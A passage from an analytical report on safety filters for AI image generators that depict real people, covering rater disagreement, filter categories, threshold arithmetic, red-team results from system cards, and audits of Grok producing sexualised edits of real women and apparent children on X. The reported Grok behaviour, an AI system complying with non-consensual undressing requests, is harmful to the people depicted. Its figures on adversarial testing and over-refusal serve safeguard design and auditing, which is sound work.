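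Neither paper settles how raters respond to a particular person's identity. The images showed different social groups, and raters knew from the request that they were looking at, say, a "beautiful secretary". But the researchers did not vary whether the secretary was real, famous or under 18, or whether she had agreed to the picture. It is therefore unknown whether raters would change their labels, or agree more, if the file identified her as a colleague of the user. A company could find out cheaply by giving the same harmless swimwear picture to several groups of raters, each with a different file. If the guideline works, the labels should change with the file, and raters within each group should mostly agree.

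### What a majority vote throws away

Companies usually want one label per picture, so they take a majority vote or an average of three to five raters. This works well when the raters have the same information and standards, because occasional slips cancel out, but it works badly when a few raters know or notice something that the others don't.

To estimate how often the choice of raters would change the outcome, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters would each probably flag 24 to 28 that a panel of everyone else would pass. That is only about one image in 17, but the mistakes consistently affect the same groups. The image with the slur shows that a minority can also be more lenient than the majority, so a company shouldn't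 simply adopt the strictest view.

Recognition is a clearer case because the minority is right. Suppose a user makes a swimwear picture of a regional newsreader from her photograph, and the file leaves out both the photograph and her name. One rater in five recognises her, and the others take her for an invented woman. With five raters, at least one will recognise her 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), but three or more will only 6% of the time, so the majority will nearly always pass the picture. Adding raters makes this worse, since with 25 the chance that most of them recognise her falls below one in a thousand.

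Letting any single rater block a picture would protect the newsreader, but it would also give every prudish or careless rater a veto. If each rater independently flags 10% of harmless pictures by mistake, a panel of five will block 41% of them (1 − 0.9⁵). The company can avoid most of these mistaken blocks by asking any rater who flags a picture to name the person in it, then having a specialist compare it with published photographs of that person. The panel doesn't need to vote on who is depicted, because that is a question of fact.

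Nobody can check a disagreement about values this way. If Black raters find a picture demeaning and most white raters don't, policy staff have to decide whose view counts, and they can only do so if they see the groups' scores separately. Getting separate scores takes many raters. Rastogi and colleagues paid each participant $22.50, so labeling their 1,000 images cost about $14 per image. A company could afford that for a sample of disputed pictures but hardly for millions.

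They also tried a cheaper substitute, a small language model told to answer as, for example, an Asian woman in her fifties. Its scores correlated with the real group's at 0.23, compared with 0.02 without such a description. Larger models may do better, but a model playing a member of a group still cannot recognise someone's colleague, and a human panel is unlikely to either. For a private individual, the label will depend on whether the company kept the source photograph and the request, and let the rater see them.

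## Building the filter and setting its threshold

A filter has to make the rater's decision about every request, often within a second, using only the facts the company gives it and without consulting a specialist. Policy staff therefore have to choose those facts and set the confidence threshold for blocking a picture beforehand.

### From request to finished picture

OpenAI's September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes the three checks mentioned earlier, which cover the request, any uploaded photograph and the finished picture. A violation at either of the first two stops the generator from making a picture, while the third can only withhold one that already exists. The table uses the example of a user who uploads a photograph of his colleague and asks for a realistic picture of her on a beach in a bikini. It shows what information about her could be available to the software at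 each check, judging from OpenAI's description.

| Check | Is she real? | Is she under 18? | Has she agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Yes, if the user names her or calls her a colleague | Known only if the user mentions her age | The user's word at most |
| Uploaded photograph | Very probably, but not who she is | A guess from her face | No evidence |
| Finished picture | A guess, unless the model still has the request and photograph | A guess from her face | No evidence |

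OpenAI had better evidence of consent for Sora, because people who registered a cameo had told it who could depict them. OpenAI describes no such record for Images 2.5, so its filters have to be built on an assumption about whether the person depicted has consented.

Two checks together catch more than either alone if they miss different pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test on 3,112 prompts that staff designed to produce forbidden pictures. A grading model classified 685 of the resulting pictures as breaking the rules. The prompt check alone flagged 529 of these (77%), the image check alone flagged 598 (87%), and together they flagged 658 (96%). If their misses had been unrelated, both checks would have missed about 20 of the same pictures (685 × 0.228 × 0.127). They both missed 27, so their misses overlapped only a little more than expected by chance.

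The prompt check caught 60 pictures that the image check missed. Some may have looked harmless to anyone who didn't know the request named a real person, but OpenAI does not report them by category.

The same test shows why recall alone is a poor measure of safety. In the generator's "thinking" mode, which often turns a forbidden request into an acceptable picture, 6.7% of the pictures broke the rules, compared with 22% in standard mode. The filters caught a smaller share of the forbidden pictures in thinking mode (87.5%), but such pictures would have reached users about equally often, in 0.8% of attempts compared with 0.9% in standard mode.

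A model also did the grading, and OpenAI used the consensus of ten of its judgments. This reduces the effect of occasional errors, but if the model fails to detect that an image shows a real person, it will probably make the same error in all ten judgments.

### Categories in open filters

Several developers have released downloadable filters and listed the categories they cover. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) describes one with nine categories, including violence, nudity, weapons and animal cruelty. None of its rules mentions minors, consent, privacy or whether the person is real. Its harassment rule covers attacks based on traits such as race, religion and sex, so the picture of the colleague in a bikini would break no rule. A picture of her holding a beer might break one, because the developers' examples of violations include a person with a bottle of alcohol.

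The three categories in *ShieldGemma 2* don't cover her either. Meta's Llama Guard 4 comes closer to covering her. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 categories, including child exploitation, damaging falsehoods about a "real, living person", and sensitive information about private individuals. However, Meta did not design the filter to judge a picture without text, and the filter does not support AI-generated pictures. An image company could use it to check the colleague's photograph together with the request, but not to check the fake.

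*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter from the Chinese company Ant Group that covers more than 80 types of risk, including child sexual abuse, leaks of private information and attacks on political figures. The last type includes "malicious caricature", which American law protects under *Hustler v. Falwell*. The filter has no separate rule about fake nudes of private adults, only a general one about pornography.

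*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), another filter, has a privacy category and rules against sexualising minors. Its nudity rules use ten facts about a picture, such as whether it shows swimwear, exposed genitals or a medical setting. The ten facts do not include whether the person is real or whether she agreed.

| Filter | Rule about minors | Rule about real people | Rule about privacy |
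|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | No | No | No |
| ShieldGemma 2 | No | No | No |
| Llama Guard 4 | Yes | Damaging falsehoods | Yes |
| SingGuard | Yes | Attacks on political figures | Yes |
| PolicyShiftGuard | Yes | Not in its nudity rules | Yes |

A company that allows nudes of invented adults, as Musk described for Grok, can't rely on these default categories because they don't distinguish the colleague from the invented woman.

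### Giving the filter a written rule

The alternative is a filter that takes the company's own policy as input each time. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small open model with no fixed list of categories. The company supplies context, a yes-or-no question and the material to judge. For the beach picture, the context could state that the user uploaded a photograph of a real woman and that the service has no record of her consent. The question could be whether the new picture shows her in more revealing clothing. The same picture of an invented woman would come with different context and could get a different answer.

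Such models needn't be large. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model can match or beat much larger filters with fixed categories. But a model that accepts a policy may not follow it. *ShieldGemma 2* also accepts custom policies, although its developers trained it for only three. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* similarly criticizes LlavaGuard, whose developers advertised it as configurable but trained and tested it on a single set of categories. Helff and colleagues did test whether LlavaGuard would let a picture through when they switched off the category the picture violated. That test is useful, but a company that wants to protect the colleague needs to add a rule rather than switch off a category.

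Song and colleagues tested how well filters adjust when a policy becomes stricter or looser. They paired 265 images with policies for different settings, so that the right answer for an image depended on the policy. For example, a woman in a bikini is acceptable under their social media policy but not under their family policy. A filter scores a point only if it judges an image correctly under both policies. A filter that ignored the policy would score 0 out of 100, and one that guessed at random would average 25.

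ShieldGemma 2 scored 4.5 and Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6, though the test was unfair to Llama Guard 4 if it included pictures without user text. Two general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored 45.5 and 50.6, and stronger models have since replaced them. The larger version of PolicyShiftGuard, which its developers trained on pairs of this kind, scored 72.1, but its accuracy fell from 86% on the kinds of policy in its training data to 70% on new ones.

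New prohibitions seem especially hard to enforce. When Bai and colleagues changed the rules, SingGuard's most careful mode was right 74% of the time overall, but only 57% of the time when the new rule forbade something the old rules allowed. A rule against putting real people in swimwear is this kind of prohibition, because most filters classify swimwear as harmless.

They also found that checking one rule at a time was more reliable than asking about every rule at once. A company could therefore ask separately whether the person looks under 18, whether the picture is sexual and whether it resembles the uploaded photograph. Having SingGuard reason through each rule helped less, raising its accuracy under changed rules from 72% to 74% while increasing the time per item from 0.4 to 7.3 seconds.

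The swimwear rules in Song and colleagues' test depend on the setting, not on who is wearing the swimwear. A company could test whether its filter uses the fact that someone is real by submitting the same beach picture twice and changing only the sentence in the context that says whether the person is real. If both scores are the same, the filter isn't using that information.

### From a score to a decision

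Some filters return a score instead of a verdict. ShieldGemma 2, for instance, answers whether an image breaks a policy, and software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "Yes" and "No". Leaving out two adjustable settings, the formula is:

score = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.12 and "No" has 0.48, the score is 0.12 ÷ 0.60, or 0.2.

A company can treat a score of 0.2 as a 20% chance of harm only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the pictures with that score break the rule. Mistral describes Shieldstral's scores as calibrated, but calibration can fail when the mix of pictures changes. If far more users are making fakes of colleagues than the developers expected, a score of 0.2 may correspond to a risk much higher than 20%.

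Suppose the score is calibrated and call it *p*. Let c_b be the cost of blocking a harmless picture and c_m the cost of passing a harmful one. Blocking is a mistake only if the picture is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_b. Passing is a mistake only if the picture is harmful, so its expected cost is *p* × c_m. Blocking is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × c_b < *p* × c_m,

which rearranges to

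*p* > c_b ÷ (c_b + c_m).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. If passing a harmful picture is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, it is 0.1, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from a company's threshold how it weighs the two kinds of error, even if no one there has considered the question. With a threshold of 0.01, the company is willing in borderline cases to refuse 99 harmless pictures to stop one harmful one. Raising the threshold to 0.8 means treating a wrongful block as four times as bad as a wrongful pass.

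Which filter is best can depend on how much worse it is to miss a harmful image than to flag a harmless one. In the sexual-content test that Google's developers ran for *ShieldGemma 2*, about 195 of roughly 500 images broke the policy. Going by the published precision and recall, Google's filter missed about 20 of these and wrongly flagged about 25 harmless images, while GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, missed about 4 and wrongly flagged about 89. The developers ranked the filters by F1, which weights precision and recall equally, and their filter scored 88.6 to GPT-4o mini's 80.3.

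If misses and false alarms each count as 1, ShieldGemma 2 is better, with an error total of 45 compared with 93 for GPT-4o mini. But if each miss counts as 9, ShieldGemma 2's total rises to 205 and GPT-4o mini's to only 125. Lowering ShieldGemma 2's threshold might close that gap, which is a good reason to prefer a filter that returns a score.

### A cost for each kind of depicted person

Policy staff have to choose how much weight to give each kind of error, because the software can't work that out. The reasonable choice depends on who is depicted. The figures below are invented, but a company has to adopt something like them, openly or not.

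| Picture | c_b : c_m | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Cartoon of a head of state | 4:1 | 0.8 | Blocking satire is worse than letting through a crude joke |
| Invented adult in swimwear | 1:1 | 0.5 | Neither mistake does much damage |
| Private adult in swimwear | 1:9 | 0.1 | She suffers from a wrongful pass |
| Sexual picture of someone who may be a child | 1:99 | 0.01 | A wrongful pass may be a serious crime |

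A calibrated score of 0.05 would let the first three pictures through and block the fourth. Someone who thinks the colleague deserves more protection can argue for a ratio of 1:99 in her case too, which would block her picture. This disagreement is about values, and an engineer has no special qualification to settle it.

The filter often can't determine which row applies. Suppose it estimates that a sexual picture has a 0.6% chance of showing a child and a 6% chance of showing a real adult who never agreed. Separate filters with thresholds of 1% and 10% would both pass it. But suppose the loss is 99 for passing the first kind of picture, 9 for passing the second, and 1 for blocking an acceptable picture. The expected loss from passing this one is then 0.006 × 99 + 0.06 × 9, or about 1.13, while the expected loss from blocking it is 0.934 × 1, or about 0.93, so the service should block it.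 Adding up the risks protects people better than testing each one separately, although it requires a company to measure all these losses on one scale.

Even a company that refuses sexual pictures of anyone who might be a child has to decide how small a chance counts as "might". Many people would object that no number of lost beach pictures could outweigh one sexual picture of a child. Taken literally, this makes c_m infinite and the threshold zero, so the filter would block every picture it couldn't clear with complete certainty, including landscapes.

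The colleague may never learn that a picture got through, so a company that estimates c_m from complaints will tend to set it too low for private individuals. Joanne Jang argues that companies underrate small everyday benefits, which implies the opposite error, setting c_b too low. She may be right about political jokes, which do little damage when they go wrong, but her argument is much weaker for edits that undress someone.

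OpenAI already varies its thresholds depending on who is depicted. When Sora's software detected a possible minor in an upload, it applied what OpenAI calls "even tighter safety thresholds" to the videos that followed. OpenAI does not publish the thresholds or how it weighed refusing harmless videos against allowing harmful ones, so outsiders can't tell how many harmless videos it was prepared to refuse.

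Giving every harmful picture the same weight is also crude, because some do far more damage than others. *SafeAtlas-VL* introduces a dataset with 1.5 million training examples and an ordered five-level scale instead of a safe-or-unsafe label. A company could use filters trained on such data to give more severe pictures more weight, if the scale reflects harm to the person depicted as well as distress to the viewer.

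### Results for real people

OpenAI's results for Sora 2 are unusual because they separate real likenesses from other people. The company's test used thousands of prompts from people who were trying to get around its rules. For adult nudity and sexual content, the results were:

| Person in the video | Forbidden videos blocked | Allowed videos let through |
|---|---:|---:|
| No real likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
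| Real likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |

The filters missed 4.0% of the forbidden videos without a real likeness but only 1.6% of those with one. They also wrongly blocked fewer of the allowed videos with a real likeness, 2.4% compared with 3.8% of those without. A stricter threshold for real people can't alone explain both differences, because it would have blocked more allowed videos.

So something else must have differed. The filters may have had better information, since Sora could identify when a video used someone's cameo. The rule may also have been easier to apply, because OpenAI forbade even "racy" videos of real people, so the filters did not have to separate racy videos from explicit ones. Or the test prompts with real people may have been easier to judge. OpenAI's figures don't distinguish between these explanations, but the first two would suggest that giving a filter information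 about who is depicted can reduce both kinds of mistake.

The results for Images 2.5 are much less informative about real people. OpenAI sorts them by content, such as violence, hate and self-harm. It puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", together with religious satire, attempts to bypass the filters and several other things. With Sunburst, one of the two models in the release, users were shown an unsafe image for 1.64% of the prompts in this category, compared with 1.09% overall.

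OpenAI does not report how many prompts it used in each category, but the percentages are consistent with about 914 under "Other", 15 of which produced an unsafe picture that got through. The published average does not show the failure rate for real people. If 100 of the 914 prompts concerned real people, that rate could be anywhere from zero to 15%, depending on how many of the 15 failures were among them.

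"Other" also looks worse after excluding prompts for which the generator made a safe picture anyway, which were about three-quarters of the "Other" prompts. Of the rest, about one in 16 put an unsafe picture on the screen (1.64 out of 25.5), compared with about one in 170 for sexual prompts (0.52 out of 89.6). The filters seem to be much better at stopping nudity than at stopping whatever is in "Other". That would be unsurprising if many of the failures were fakes of real people, since software can detect nudity in a picture but not whether the person shown agreed to it.

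The sexual category's percentages are consistent with a single failure in 193 prompts, which is too few to establish a rate. The card also doesn't separate nudes of real people from nudes of invented ones. OpenAI could fix both problems by reporting results for real adults, invented adults and minors separately, as it partly did for Sora.

### Over-refusal and ordinary use

All these tests used adversarial prompts, which people or software write to produce forbidden pictures. Such prompts help find weaknesses and compare two versions of a filter, but they can't show how often ordinary users see a forbidden picture, because that also depends on how many users ask for one. A failure rate of 1.64% on adversarial prompts could mean ten forbidden pictures a day or ten thousand.

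Over-refusal depends even more on the choice of prompts. Testers measure it by submitting requests that the rules allow and counting the refusals. In its March 2025 tests of GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI used both prompts from people who had tried to defeat the safeguards and prompts that reflected real use. It also tested the filters with and without refusals by the chat model that passes requests to the generator.

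| Prompts | Safeguards | Unsafe results | Allowed requests refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Adversarial | Filters only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Adversarial | Filters and chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Realistic | Filters only | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Realistic | Filters and chat model | 6.8% | 0.7% |

On adversarial prompts, the chat model's refusals removed about a third of the unsafe results but more than doubled the wrongful refusals. On realistic prompts, they made little difference to either. Most people ask for things like birthday cards, while adversarial testers stay close to the boundary of the rules, where even an allowed request looks suspicious.

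Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 1,000 of them are forbidden. A filter that wrongly refuses 0.7% of the permitted requests would block about 7,000 of them a day, and one that wrongly refuses 14.4% would block about 144,000.

More surprisingly, the safeguards failed more often on realistic prompts (6.8%) than on adversarial ones (2.9%), so a company can't assume that its adversarial results are a worst case. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but ordinary users may phrase forbidden requests less conspicuously than testers do.

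Even the realistic test provides little evidence about people like the colleague, because it used only text prompts and no uploaded photographs. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no over-refusal rate. The 77% of prompts that ended in a safe picture in the Images 2.5 test can't be used to estimate that rate, because OpenAI designed all of them to produce a forbidden picture.

A useful over-refusal test for depicted people would include requests that look forbidden but aren't. For example, a 22-year-old with a young face might want to change the background of her holiday photograph, a novelist might give an invented character a full name, or a cartoonist might draw a senator taking a bribe. The test would also need to include people who upload pictures of themselves. Testers would have to record who each user was, because otherwise the grader might count a refusal to edit someone's own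 photograph as a success.

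## Checking a released system: Grok on X

OpenAI designed and graded the tests in its own system cards, but most public scrutiny of Grok's image tools came from journalists, campaign groups and academics. They could see what the chatbot posted on X but not which requests it had refused. Their counts show how much Grok produced before X adopted its rule about real people, but they show much less about how well the rule worked.

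### From an editing feature to a ban

Users on X can send public requests to Grok's account. X added a feature for altering real photographs on 29 December 2025, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A user could reply to a woman's post and ask Grok to show her in a bikini, and Grok would publish the image in the same thread. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

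On 9 January X limited the account's image tools to paying users, and on 14 January it announced the block on putting real people in revealing clothing. Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, so the filter apparently used a narrow definition of "revealing".

The block was also limited to X. In the separate Grok app and on its website, users could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from a European non-profit, describes material there far more explicit than anything on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. Someone who made a fake of a colleague in the app could post it in the office chat a minute later. The block made creating and sharing such images less convenient and removed an instant audience, but the company still offered the capability.

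IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that in June WIRED still found sexualised fakes of famous women made with Grok, but researchers told the magazine that the new filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people. Fewer such images were appearing on X, and some users were complaining about the tighter moderation.

### What regulators have done

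Regulators moved quickly in January but have taken much longer to reach conclusions. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open, with no findings. By then Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a largely unrelated fault in its age checks for pornography. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

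The Grok app is mostly outside Ofcom's authority. In February Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet, unless the picture is pornographic or the user can share it with other users of the chatbot. For pornography, the duty is to check viewers' ages, which doesn't protect the woman in the picture. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, opened its own investigation of X and xAI that month. Privacy law may suit the problem better, because a photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data wherever someone uploads it.

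On 26 January, the European Commission opened a case into X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. One question is whether X should have sent the Commission a risk assessment of Grok's functions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*). The case was still undecided on 3 December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), published that day, reported that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item".

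Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to include it. AI Forensics reads the Act more narrowly and thinks it does not cover Grok's own app and website, which would let the company move harmful features there. An EU ban on nudification tools began to apply the same week Vergnolle's article appeared. She doubts that new prohibitions will achieve much if the Commission doesn't enforce the existing ones.

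California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in mid-January and soon demanded that xAI stop the creation and distribution of the images, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). A month later his office was still investigating, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

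Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November, accusing them of breaking consumer protection law by leaving out safeguards that are standard in the industry (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Associated Press). The claim focuses on how the companies designed the product, so the states may not have to prove who appears in each picture or whether she agreed. SpaceX's AI subsidiary replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. This poorly describes what happened in December, when simple requests were enough and nobody had to get around a safeguard, according to AI Forensics.

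### Scaling up from 20,000 images

The best-known figure about Grok is that it made three million sexualised images in 11 days. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, which took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts. The Center classified 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, and 101 of those seemed to show children. The estimate for all of Grok's images is

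count in the sample × (all images ÷ images in the sample).

Each sampled image therefore represents about 231 images on X. Multiplying gives about 3 million sexualised images and about 23,000 of children.

The figure for children is much less certain because it is based on only 101 images, and another random sample of 20,000 might have contained 90 or 115. The standard error of a count of rare cases is roughly its square root, here about 10, so a 95% interval of about two standard errors each way runs from 81 to 121 images. Multiplying by 231 gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. For all sexualised images, the sampling error is only about 30,000 either way, or 1%.

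These margins don't include errors in classifying the images. The Center used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each image looked like a photograph, whether it was sexualised and how old the person was, according to Red Hot Cyber. Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* adds that a manual review confirmed the cases of people who appeared to be under 18. Such a review can remove adults the model mistook for children, but not add children it missed. If the model missed one child in five, the sample contained about 126 sexualised images of children and the total was about 29,000, which is outside the range for sampling error.

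The Center also defined "sexualised" broadly, to include images of anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. All the photorealistic versions of the beach picture would count, and so would Musk's picture of himself. The Center did not establish whether the people shown had consented, so three million is not an estimate of non-consensual images. Some of the people may be imaginary, and xAI's rules are looser for imaginary adults.

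Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, but the evidence doesn't support "at least", because 23,000 is the middle of a range. Some of the images counted may also not be CSAM, since they may show a child in swimwear without meeting a legal test of indecency. But the figure leaves out cartoon images of children, which the Center counted separately and estimated at about 9,900.

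A separate count supports the Center's estimate of how much sexualised imagery Grok posted. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, on 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's 4.4 million posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center's total included almost two million images of women. However, neither count could distinguish a fake of a stranger from a picture that the woman had requested herself.

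### Before and after the restrictions

Unlike the other groups, AI Forensics repeated its measurement at a later date. For its first report, *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. Google's Gemini labelled them, and a manual check of 100 images agreed with its figures on clothing. In 53% of the images, someone wore minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. By 13–14 January, the share had fallen below 10%.

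This is good evidence that something changed, but not that the rule about real people caused the change. X announced that rule on 14 January, when AI Forensics had nearly finished its second measurement. The limit to paying users had taken effect five days earlier. It would have reduced the number of images, since verified users had accounted for only 22% of them, but it would not have reduced the *share* showing bikinis unless paying users wanted different pictures. X may have tightened its filters before announcing the rule, or many users may have got bored with asking for bikinis.

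The share of people in minimal attire is also a poor measure of compliance with a rule about real people. The percentage in the second sample would be the same whether every bikini picture showed an invented woman, in which case Grok was following the rule perfectly, or a real one, in which case the filter was still failing, only less often.

Bouchaud's figures on age need similar care. Gemini classified 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing people who looked "18 years old or younger", a group that includes some adults. Most of these were not sexual. A manual search of the 400 found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. The Center's count was 101 in a sample the same size as Bouchaud's, but its sample ran until 8 January and it defined sexualised images more broadly.

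Bouchaud also collected indirect evidence about consent. In a set of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. This fits the women's accounts of strangers altering their photographs. But the 50,000 posts included questions as well as image requests, and the author of a post can't always give consent, because the photograph may show someone else, such as an actress whose picture a fan has posted.

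### Three per cent of image conversations

A later study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), gives more direct evidence on whether the block worked. It examined what Grok published between 19 February and 27 March, more than a month after X announced the block. After X refused their request for data under the Digital Services Act, the researchers, at Delft University of Technology, used ten accounts of their own to collect conversations from Grok's public replies page. Of about 2 million conversations, 51,477 contained an image that Grok had made, and the researchers could still open the images in 50,041.

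An open model, Qwen3.5, read each conversation and compared the pictures before and after Grok's edit. It flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok seemed to have complied. One researcher then checked all of these and confirmed 1,526 (58%), or 3.05% of all conversations. Without this check, the estimate would have been 5.3%. The team used a single checker to limit how many people had to see the images.

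To test the labels, three researchers independently judged 200 conversations, half of them flagged. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was about 0.73. They disagreed about whether the person was real, whether the two pictures showed the same person, and whether the result was intimate.

The model's recall in this test was about 98%, which is what one missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations would produce. The full collection had 47,398 unflagged conversations. If the model missed one case per hundred there too, it missed about 470, and the true rate was nearer 4%. A single miss is far too little evidence to fix the number, but recall in the full collection could be much lower than 98%, because unflagged conversations made up a much smaller share of the test than of the collection.

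Whatever the exact rate, the block did not stop all of these images. Grok kept making them throughout the five weeks, and their daily share reached slightly above 6% on one day. The 3% figure does not measure how often the block failed, because the researchers analysed only conversations in which Grok produced an image. The block would have stopped 95% of requests for these images if Grok had refused another 30,000, but only about half if it had refused 1,500.

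Only 5.2% of the study's confirmed conversations involved a change into swimwear, so a rule aimed at bikinis would probably miss most of them. Three-quarters combined at least two kinds of change, many of which look harmless on their own. Checking each message for forbidden words would miss much of this, so a filter has to compare the final picture with the original photograph.

The 1,526 cases came from 839 accounts, and the nine most active accounts were responsible for a fifth of the cases. By then X had restricted the Grok account's image tools to subscribers, so it presumably had payment details for these users. Suspending the most active users quickly would have prevented many images without making the filter stricter for anyone else, provided that they didn't come back under other names.

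### Who the targets were

Fontana and colleagues also tried to establish who was in the pictures. About 81% of the targets appeared to be women. The human annotators agreed almost perfectly on the targets' apparent gender, and the model matched their final labels 99.5% of the time.

Their figures on fame are much less reliable. The model classified 25.1% of the targets as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities and 22.7% as private individuals, with the rest divided among adult content creators, politicians and "other". It used the text and images of each conversation but could not search the web. Two people labelled a random 200 of the targets without seeing the model's labels, and their agreement was only 0.441. After they settled their differences, the model's label matched theirs in 52% of cases.

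The annotators' disagreement is understandable. They had little beyond a target's picture and some profile information, and a woman who posts gym videos to 3,000 followers could reasonably count as a content creator or a private individual. The researchers call their figure for private individuals conservative because some people in the other categories may be private, but some people labelled private may also be creators. The model labelled 414 of 1,822 targets private, or about 23%. If a third of those labels are wrong and a fifth of the other targets are private, the true share is about 31%. If half are wrong and only 5% of the others are private, it is about 15%.

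Private people seem to be a larger share of the targets on the forum 4chan. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 sexual images and videos from a board where users ask one another to make fakes. They found that 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, the figure cited earlier. Gemini classified the targets, and a person counted as a celebrity only if a second Gemini agent confirmed it. The system was right on 88% of 100 images that people had labelled. At that error rate, the true share of non-celebrities would be about 44% if every error was a celebrity the system failed to recognise, and about 68% if every error was a non-celebrity it labelled as a celebrity.

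The percentage is also a share of items, not people, so one woman who appears in 30 pictures counts 30 times. The researchers treated every AI-generated sexual image on the board as a fake of a real person, so any invented woman would count as a non-celebrity.

Cui and colleagues compare their result with the 4.7% found in earlier research and conclude that fakes have shifted towards ordinary people. Some shift is likely, since a user now needs only one photograph and no technical skill to make a fake. But much of the earlier work studied MrDeepFakes, a site that allowed only celebrity targets, while 4chan lets users request fakes of anyone, so part of the increase must come from the sites' different rules.

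The 4chan and Grok figures are compatible once we allow for their different definitions of a celebrity. Cui and colleagues count an influencer with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity, whereas Fontana and colleagues have separate categories for creators. Between 23% and 71% of the targets in the Grok data would be non-celebrities under Cui and colleagues' definition, depending on how many of the creators and "others" have followings that large.

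The long list of targets matters more to a filter designer than the exact percentage. The two people Fontana and colleagues identified most often each appeared in only 28 of the 1,526 conversations. This spread is another reason to rely on the uploaded photograph rather than a list of famous names.

### Filling in the missing facts

None of the researchers could look up the facts on which X's rule, or the law, depends. They had to infer or assume them.

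| Count | Is the person real? | Is the person a child? | Did the person consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Judged only whether the image looked like a photograph | Apparent age, with a manual review | Not established |
| Bouchaud | Identified some public figures | Apparent age, including 18-year-olds | Not established |
| Fontana and colleagues | Judged from the conversation and pictures | Not recorded | Inferred from the user's wording |
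| Cui and colleagues | Assumed | Not recorded | Assumed not |

Fontana and colleagues did the most to account for consent. They separated 57 requests in which users wrote as if they were the person pictured from 1,469 that referred to someone else. Leaving out the 57 lowers the estimate from 3.05% to 2.94%. The researchers acknowledge that wording is weak evidence of consent. A user can write "me" about a photograph of a colleague, or have a friend's permission to edit the friend's photograph.

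Testers can avoid this problem by supplying the facts themselves. After X announced its restrictions, nine Reuters reporters told the Grok chatbot that the people in the pictures did not consent. It still produced sexualised images at times, according to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*. This is stronger evidence about the filter than any of the large counts, because the reporters knew what Grok had been told. But a test by nine people can't establish how often such requests succeed among millions of users.

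A proper audit would combine the two methods. Volunteers could submit photographs of themselves and of one another, with permission, so the testers would know which edits were forbidden. X's records could show how many real requests the filter refused and how many of those came from people editing their own pictures. Outside researchers can't see these records, but Ofcom can demand information from X and has sent it a series of legally binding requests.

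## Complaints, removal and appeal

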